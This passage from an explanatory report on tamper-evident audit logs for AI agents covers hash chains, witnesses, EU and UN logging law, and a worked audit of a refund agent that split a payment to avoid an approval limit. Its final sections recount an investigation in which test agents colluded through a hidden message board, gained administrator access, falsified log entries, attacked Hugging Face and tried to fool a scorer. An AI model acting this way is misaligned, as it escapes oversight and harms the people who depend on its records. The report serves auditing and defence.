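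The tree also supports a second kind of proof, that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Without it, an auditor with two roots from different days could tell that the log had changed, but not whether someone had altered old entries or only added new ones.

### Witnesses outside the shop

A witness is an outside party that keeps copies of the log's root, or of the latest hash in a chain, usually with the number of entries. It doesn't need to see the entries themselves. If a witness recorded "4 entries, 08fa" at 10:05, the shop can't later pass off the three-entry log as the original.

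The witness has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if an append-only log runs inside the operator's own systems, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

Witnesses protect only the log entries covered by a root they have already received. If the shop sends a root once an hour, it can delete the second payment and rebuild the log before it sends the next one.

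The shop could also show different logs to different people, giving the customer's lawyer a root for the four-entry log and the auditor a root for the three-entry log. Each log would pass every check by itself. Crosby and Wallach therefore have clients pass the roots they receive to several auditors, who compare them and demand proof that they belong to the same history. Publishing each root where everyone can see it would also work. Their design requires no trust in the log's operator, but it does need at least one honest auditor and someone to run the checks.

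### From website certificates to agent logs

Certificate Transparency brought this approach into wide use. It covers the certificates browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website and, as Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?*, uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach had described. Anyone can search its public logs for suspicious certificates and audit the logs themselves. A log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log isn't operating correctly.

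In February 2026, *Right to History* stated that nobody had yet used such logs to audit agents' actions at the operating-system level, and proposed a system that does so. Others have since built similar logs at the tool-call level.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine all the pieces described so far. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the proposed action, the policy decision, any approval, what actually ran and what changed, along with where the agent's information, code and instructions came from. It adds the event to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and links it to the previous batch:

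R_t = H(M_t || R_{t−1})

It then publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Only this 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous one go on the ledger.

The researchers added one layer at a time and measured the effect on logs of 10,000 artificial events. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions.

| Layer added | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Rival versions detected |
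|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain log) | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| Published roots | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The chain missed changes at one position in ten, the last, because no entry follows it, as in the refund log. The last column, on rival versions, matters most if the shop itself is under suspicion. A rival version is a second log that begins with the same entries as the original and has correct hashes throughout, like the employee's rebuilt log. Neither the chain nor the trees detected any rival versions without a published root to compare them with. The other detection rates apply when someone tampers with an entry without repairing the hashes after it.

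The delay is negligible, although preparing the blockchain transaction took about 30 milliseconds once every 100 events. This speed also helps a forger, because at 48 microseconds per event, an operator could rebuild a log of a million entries in under a minute.

Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates are based on the computing charges for 100 transactions on a test network. At one event per second, publishing a root every 100 events would leave the newest entries unprotected for up to 100 seconds.

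Bindschaedler and colleagues don't recommend a blockchain for every log. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service or shared transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already agree on whom to trust. They did not measure these alternatives. The shop could probably manage with its outside auditor or payment provider as a witness.

*halo-record* is a simpler open-source package that developers can add to an existing agent. It writes one line for each action and chains the lines with SHA-256. It first puts each record into a standard form so that the order of fields can't change the hash. A witness receives only the number of records and the latest hash. Zorz (2026) reported in August that most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying it out. The package's creator, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by running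 a witness service. He says software vendors adopt the package because it helps them close sales.

Outside witnesses are not yet standard in other tools. Microsoft's draft specification for its agent toolkit allows for them, but in the current preview, the function that should send out a log's summary only marks it as stored locally.

### What a valid log can still get wrong

A hash chain can preserve a false entry. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a coding harness that kept a hash chain over its own log. They made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

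Software can have the same effect without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had gaps in their logs where replies had been rejected. If the refund agent ran on such a harness and its model sent both payment calls at once, the log would show one payment followed by another. The auditor would lose the best evidence that the model had planned the split from the start.

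The documentation for *halo-record* says that fingerprints held by an outside party can establish completeness. They can reveal that someone deleted a record after the outside party received the fingerprint, but they can't reveal the second payment if the agent never recorded it.

Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this limit in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. The argument applies to the refund case because the agent could make one payment and record it, or make two and record only the first. The log, its signatures and the witness's copy would be identical either way, so no check that uses only these can determine which happened.

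Certificate Transparency partly addresses the problem of unlogged events, which agent logs usually don't. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) says browsers are eventually intended to reject any certificate missing from the logs, which would force issuers to log them all. A refund, by contrast, reaches the customer whether or not anyone logs it. The shop could similarly have its payment gateway refuse any request without a signed receipt from the log. This would make unlogged payments through that gateway much harder, but it would not make the entries true.

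### Recording outside the agent's reach

A better remedy is to record with a separate program. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a service on another machine checks each tool call and records its decision in a hash chain. The agent's software holds no keys, so it can't sign a substitute log. Ideally, the people who run the agent shouldn't have the log's signing key either.

Each entry in *aiAuthZ* also has a sequence number, and the checking software reports a gap in the numbers separately from an altered entry. Gaps can reveal entries that were lost by accident or deleted carelessly. But if the recorder assigns the numbers, anyone who rebuilds the log can renumber it. The shop would get stronger evidence by numbering payment requests at the gateway and having the payment service store the same numbers.

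The most useful check in the refund case is to compare the log with the payment service's own list and look for payments missing from either one. A payment that appears only in the log may have failed, or someone may have invented the entry.

Zhao works through a similar case, in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway lists four. The log passes its checks, so only comparing the two records reveals the fourth email. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it, because a person could have used the same account. The shop should therefore give its agent a payment service account that nobody else uses.

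Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. Their second recorder sat outside the harness, copied all traffic with the model, and noted which programs ran and which files changed. Using rules fixed in advance, they compared the two records and found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test on five log formats, they found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules they chose beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. They reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after reading those logs, so the later test is better evidence.

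Careful reading was a poor substitute. In another set of 115 altered logs, the best language model detected about half of the alterations and rarely flagged an unaltered log. A panel of people detected 37%.

The second recorder doesn't catch everything either. If a harness passes a failed test to the model as a success, the copied traffic contains the same false result. The researchers caught this in all 11 cases because they had also recorded the test program's own output. Whoever runs the second recorder could also rewrite its log. In one set of runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls and found that they matched exactly. The shop might be able to get the same check from its provider, but the copies would only cover what passed between the harness and the model.

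Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model also found no such record.

Separation matters more if the agent may try to hide what it did. Current systems still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour, according to *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an October article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (Rein, 2026). Recent incidents left a lot of evidence, although the July 2026 incident also involved falsified entries. Rein argues that this evidence is useful only while the agent can't interfere with the systems that collect it. People should therefore treat everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and the software that records and displays it as security-critical infrastructure.

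This standard makes sense even for a shop that trusts its agent. Many companies treat monitoring as a convenience for engineers, and may review a change to a dashboard much less closely than a change to the payment system. But an auditor who reads a sound log through faulty display software can reach the wrong conclusion. The shop should restrict who can change the log or the display software, and keep the original entries available for comparison.

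### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. If the customer asks for this and the shop deletes the text of the refund entries, the chain no longer passes its check. An auditor may then not be able to tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide a payment.

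The usual answer is to store personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. The shop can then delete the data while the chain stays valid. The hash may still reveal the data, though. If order numbers consist of "A-" and four digits, anyone could hash all 10,000 possibilities to find the one that matches. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

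Another answer is to encrypt the data and destroy the key, which also makes any encrypted copies in backups unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key, so that the shop can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But it computes those keys from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recompute an event's key after it is destroyed. Anyone with the master secret can also regenerate the batch key, according to the paper's formulas. Giving each customer a separate random key would make it much simpler to erase one customer's data.

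The service in *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted data after a set period but keeps the rest of each entry, and records the clearing in the chain. An auditor can then see that the shop removed the data on its normal schedule. Crosby and Wallach offer a way to remove whole entries. The log's operator and its users agree on a rule for deleting old events, and the operator can later prove that it deleted only the events that rule covers.

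Erasure also destroys evidence, since an auditor can't check the 300-euro limit without amounts and order numbers. If the shop already logs a code in place of each order number, it can keep the codes and amounts and destroy the key that connects them to a customer. Whether this is enough under the GDPR depends partly on whether someone could still identify the customer from the remaining details, such as the exact time of a payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the law.

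## Records that the law requires

So far, the shop has decided what to record, and a company that expects complaints may prefer to record little. The law can remove some of that choice. The EU's AI Act sets general logging requirements for many kinds of system, while the UN's rules for automated cars list each event that the car must store.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page says that these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

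- identifying situations that could make the system a risk or amount to a substantial modification of it
- helping the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

The Act lists specific records for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick people out of a crowd by comparing their faces with a database. Its log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record for other systems. Providers have to work that out from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment.

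Article 19 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws can change the period. The aai-institute takes this to mean the longer period applies, but the wording of Article 19 is "unless provided otherwise", so a data protection rule could presumably shorten it too.

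Providers only have to keep logs that are under their control. The shop's agent in the split refund case is probably not high-risk, but if it were, a shop that built the agent on a rented model would be both provider and deployer, and would have to keep its own gateway log. The company that rents out the model would not become the provider of the shop's system just by supplying the model, so the six-month duty probably wouldn't cover that company's record of the model's reasoning. That record may be the best evidence of why the agent split the payment. If the customer complained after a year, the shop might already have lawfully deleted its own log too.

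These requirements do not apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same postponed dates as for human oversight: December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for Annex I products.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the amendment also clarifies the grace period in Article 111(2). Under that article, most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring system for years without an Article 12 log.

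### The two logging standards

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason for the postponement. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

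Two of the planned standards deal with logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the international technical specification, which the European prEN 18229-1 builds on and connects to the Act. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comments.

It is unclear whether ISO/IEC 24970 has been published since. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, already uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but marks the European version as a draft. The international text is therefore probably finished or close to it, but the number doesn't prove that it has been published.

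prEN 18229-1 is further behind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months to apply it before the Annex III rules take effect.

The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. An organisation must explain and justify its criteria and the precision of its timestamps, and document what happens when the log's memory is full. Microsoft's toolkit discards the oldest events when its queue overflows, and documenting that behaviour might be enough to meet the last requirement.

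According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft requires logs to record the details of errors and how the system handled them. The logs must also include context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. In the refund case, both payments succeeded, so the error fields would be empty.

A more useful requirement is that people be able to trace connections between log entries, but it applies only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A shop that had never thought of split refunds would see no need to link two payments by order number.

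The European draft is more demanding in some respects. CEN's definition of traceability requires that an authority or the provider be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. An approval that nobody gave could therefore have its own log entry. This would help distinguish a missing approval from an unrecorded one, a problem Nian and colleagues raised. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

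### What the law leaves open

The largest gap is that Article 12 doesn't mention protecting logs against alteration. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but this doesn't cover a provider that edits its own log. An ordinary database table that the provider can change at will might satisfy Article 12's wording.

The draft standards only partly close this gap. The ISO/IEC draft requires each organisation to identify its own integrity requirements, and mentions tamper checks as something logging can include. CEN's draft has a clause on log protection. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may show compliance another way. A hash chain added so little time in the tests in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the delay is not a convincing reason for the law to omit one, although a chain would also need an outside witness.

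The international draft also imposes no fixed schema, according to VDE, and its annex offers only a sample data structure. Two providers could therefore both comply even if only one used OpenTelemetry's conventions.

Authorities can demand access to a provider's logs under Article 21, but the Act gives no matching right to a person harmed by a high-risk system. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions, but not to the log they would need to check that explanation.

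### Two recorders in an automated car

A new automated car in the EU carries two recorders that serve different purposes. The event data recorder stores data from the last few seconds before a crash and from the crash itself, including speed, braking and seat belt use. UN Regulation No. 160, which sets the technical requirements, excludes the driver's identity, the location, the date and the time.

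UN Regulation No. 157 requires a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving, to show whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on certain roads but can ask the driver to take over. Its original version, in force since January 2021, lists 11 kinds of event:

| Event | Reasons that the recorder distinguishes |
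|---|---|
| System activated | None |
| System deactivated | The driver used the off switch, steered, accelerated or braked |
| System asks the driver to take over | A planned or unplanned event; an unavailable, absent or unbuckled driver; a system failure; braking or acceleration by the driver |
| System reduces or suppresses the driver's input | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre starts | None |
| Emergency manoeuvre ends | None |
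| Event data recorder triggered | None |
| Collision detected | None |
| System begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping because the driver has not responded | None |
| Severe failure of the lane keeping system | None |
| Severe failure of the vehicle | None |

Each entry needs the date and the time to the second, accurate to within one second. If several events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order. The software version in use at each event must also be identifiable. For the refund agent, this would immediately show whether the new model was running.

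The recorders are most useful together. The event data recorder may show that the car braked too late, but not when this happened or whether a person or the system was driving. The second recorder has no speeds or camera images, but it records when a crash triggered the first recorder and whether the system was on.

The second recorder may overwrite only its oldest entries, and only when it is full. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard crash tests, and remain readable if the car loses its main power supply. Investigators must be able to read the data through a standard interface, using instructions from the manufacturer. The regulation also requires "adequate" protection against manipulation, such as erasure, which is more than Article 12 of the AI Act requires, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

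National law governs how long people keep the data and who gets access. In Germany, the Road Traffic Act normally requires deletion after six months, but after three years if the car was in an accident. The car's owner must also have the data sent to third parties who need it for a legal claim arising from the accident. This gives an injured pedestrian a way to get the evidence, which the AI Act does not.

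A newer UN regulation would cover automated driving more broadly, including vehicles with no driver. A UN working party adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June. The draft still requires a data storage system, and it adds requirements for a documented safety case and for monitoring and reporting on vehicles in use. The additions make sense because, if a car never hands over control, a list of events based on handovers leaves little to record.

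### Cruise and the missing sentence

The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has instead required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The car recorded all of this, and Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day.

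California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the full video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the finding on intent deserves some caution.

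The written reports left out the dragging too. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise described the NHTSA settlement as a step forward under new leadership and said it was committed to greater transparency.

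The problem was that the regulators depended on Cruise to select and describe the evidence, not that a recording had been altered, so a tamper-evident log would not have prevented it. A rule that the full recording must accompany the written report would have protected them better.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

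Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of video and Autopilot data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs asked for the Autopilot data, but Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' experts later recovered traces of the file from the car's computer, which proved the upload. Tesla then located the file on its servers.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Tesla denied this. Its lawyer conceded only that the company had handled the data clumsily, and argued that the data supported Tesla's case.

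On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the harm and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict does not establish that Tesla deliberately hid data. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

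Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. The law did not give anyone outside Tesla a copy of the more detailed Autopilot file on the company's servers. The experts could press Tesla for it only because the car still held evidence that the file existed. An outside witness to a log is designed to keep similar evidence that a record exists.

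### Why cars have a short list and agents do not

The car's list can be short partly because its main purpose is to establish who was driving. Only a few things can change who is driving, and they are much the same in every car. The event data recorder also has a clear trigger, since sensors can detect the sudden change in speed that a crash produces, while the split refund produced no such signal.

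A general-purpose agent may also do things its developers never listed. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point out that agents can create and carry out new sequences of actions. The outcome often depends on how models, tools, policies and people interact. According to the ISO/IEC draft, too, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

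The difference comes more from the breadth of the task than from the technology. The AI Act itself has a short, fixed list of required records for remote biometric identification, because searching a database for a face always involves the same few facts.

Agents do have some events in common with cars, mostly those in which control changes hands. The ISO/IEC draft already defines terms for taking over, releasing and transferring control. A regulator could use the car's list as a model for a small set of events that every agent must record:

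| In the car | For an agent | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| System activated | Run started | 10:02:11 |
| System asks the driver to take over | Agent or rule asks for approval | None |
| Driver overrides the system | Person refuses, edits or stops an action | None |
| Severe failure | Tool or model fails | None |
| Software version | Versions of the model, prompt and rules | Includes model v7 |

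Such a list would be easy to keep and would help in many disputes, but the split refund would look like a normal run in it. The evidence of the split is in the amounts and the order number, which are irrelevant to an agent that books flights or edits code.

The law could add lists of required records for particular actions instead of one list for all agents. For any payment, an agent might have to record the amount, the recipient, the related order or contract, and the person who approved it. That would not cover everything agents do, but payments are similar enough across businesses for a fixed list to work.

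## Reconstructing what happened from the records

The shop's auditor has to find out why nobody approved a 480-euro refund. This takes six steps: define the question, secure the records, check whether they are complete, rebuild the timeline, apply the rule in force at the time, and assign responsibility. The details below extend the invented case and assume that the shop kept good records.

### The refund audit, step by step

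The auditor first writes down a question that names one order, one day and one rule: did the agent break the shop's refund rule when it repaid the customer for order A-1093 on 12 May, and if so, who is responsible? "Why did the agent dodge the limit?" would be worse because it assumes the agent did so. Writing the question down also makes it obvious if someone later tries to narrow the audit.

Next, the shop suspends its automatic deletion of logs. Someone outside the team that runs the agent copies the traces, policy decisions, approval records and every version of the rules, and keeps model versions v6 and v7 available. The outside witness to the shop's hash chain received a hash for four entries at 10:05 on the day, and that hash matches the log.

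That match can't reveal a payment the agent never logged, so the auditor also checks the payment service's list. It shows two payments for the order, both in the log. The auditor then draws 100 of the agent's other payments at random from the service's list and finds all of them in the log too. If 3% of payments were missing from the log, a sample of 100 would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the missing share is probably below 3%. The sample has to come from the payment service because a sample from the log could never include an unlogged payment.

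Approvals are harder to check, since no outside company keeps a list of them. The approval system records when each request opens and closes, and it has no request for this order. The two employees on duty say they didn't approve the refund by phone or email either. Their statements are weaker evidence than a record, and the verdict should make clear that it relies on them.

The auditor can now build a timeline:

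| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.0 | Run starts with model v7; the customer has asked for 480 euros back on order A-1093 | Trace, stored message |
| 10:02:14.1 | Agent requests a payment of 240 euros | Trace, gateway |
| 10:02:14.7 | Payment succeeds | Payment service |
| 10:02:14.8 | Harness queries the model again | Trace |
| 10:02:16.7 | Agent requests another 240 euros | Trace, gateway |
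| 10:02:17.2 | Payment succeeds | Payment service |
| 10:02:17.3 | Model starts writing its reply that the refund is complete | Trace, stored message |

The payment service's clock ran 0.9 seconds behind the shop's, and the table corrects for this. Without the correction, the first payment would seem to have succeeded before the agent requested it.

The shop had two versions of the limit in force that day. The policy engine used revision r40, which limited each payment to 300 euros. When the auditor reruns the engine on the stored inputs, r40 allows both payments, as it did at the time. The finance team's written policy requires a person to approve any refund above 300 euros, and defines a refund as everything repaid on one order. The agent broke this policy even though it satisfied the engine's rule. Revision r41, which adds up the payments on an order, came a week later, so the auditor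 can't use it to judge this refund.

To assign responsibility, the auditor starts with the lineage graph, which shows that v7 replaced v6 the day before. The auditor then gives each version the same request 200 times, and v6 splits the refund 4 times while v7 splits it 40 times. If v7 splits every refund that v6 would have split, the version change caused the other 36 of v7's 40 splits, or 90%. The new version therefore probably contributed, but nobody can tell whether v6 would also have split this particular refund.

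The verdict fills the five slots that Nian and colleagues define:

| Slot | Finding |
|---|---|
| Action | Two payments of 240 euros on order A-1093, requested 2.6 seconds apart |
| Context | One request for 480 euros; no refused attempt; no recorded approval; the limit was in the prompt |
| Compliance | Violation of the written policy |
| Responsibility | The finance team, whose engine rule did not match its policy; the head of customer service, who approved v7 for all refunds after tests on small ones only; model v7, which produced the calls |
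| Integrity | The log matches the witness's hash and the payment service's list |

The shop did not keep the model's written reasoning, so the auditor can't say whether the model split the refund to avoid the approval step. The auditor also can't determine from the records how much blame each team deserves. The finance team could have prevented the payment whichever model was running, which seems a good reason to assign it the larger share, but that is for the shop's managers to decide.

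### Finding the faulty step in a long trace

The refund trace has only six spans, so a person can read all of it. Agents can produce traces far longer than anyone has time to read, and the obvious solution is to have a language model search them for the mistake.

Two benchmarks from 2025 showed how hard this was for the models of the time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

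*TRAIL*, by Deshpande and colleagues, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, or nearly six per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the location and type of each error.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The more lasting problem is the assumption that the decisive mistake is somewhere in the trace. In the refund case, a model might correctly select the first 240-euro payment. But the finance team made its mistake when it wrote the engine's rule, and even a perfect reading of the trace would not reveal that.

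### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides more recent evidence on a much larger scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

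The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

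The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning from one agent's run. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection can make participation look more common than it was, because it may leave out agents that read the messages and did nothing. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

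OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it, so they could have changed messages beforehand. METR found failed attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and considers it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy.

To check how complete their data was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the data captured a bit over 90% of it because most transcripts had small gaps. A sample of 100 leaves a fair margin of error. If 91 of the messages had a match, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Agents also communicated in other places, though apparently much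 less.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found entries that agents had falsified. These were small and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out subtler cases.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time stamps for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans would have recorded the times and made the estimates unnecessary.

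Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check in six days. One agent missed a large part of the data for a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

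The analysis agents also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it submitted a code change with a misleading description. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, said the first may have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. The investigators believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. A model from another company would have been a useful check, since it would be less likely to miss the same things.

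*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The common explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had found a general way to produce the answers within four hours. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to evade. Records of actions alone could hardly have supported this finding about motive.

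### Access, redaction and independence

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so it paraphrases some of the rest. OpenAI also removed details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, METR could include a statement at the top about whether anything important was missing. METR wrote that, except as noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

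The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the analysis. They could not run the main model behind the attack, an internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either.

Critics objected that few other industries would call such an investigation independent. The company under investigation chose the period, agreed the questions, controlled the data, could redact the report and will decide whether to invite the investigators back. Some critics also thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asking whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information.

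METR answers part of this in a footnote. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims. It also says that OpenAI answered questions openly and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in the data.

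In this unusually candid footnote, the investigators largely concede the critics' point about independence. Their specific findings still seem fairly reliable, because they rest on a large body of unredacted transcripts and the investigators explain where the evidence is weak. Their choice of questions is a bigger concern, because they describe in detail how the agents cooperated in one week of July but say very little about why OpenAI failed to stop them.

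### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI covers that question in its own technical report, published on the same day. The investigators did not see it beforehand, and checking it was outside their scope. It gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff link it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
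| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
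| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |
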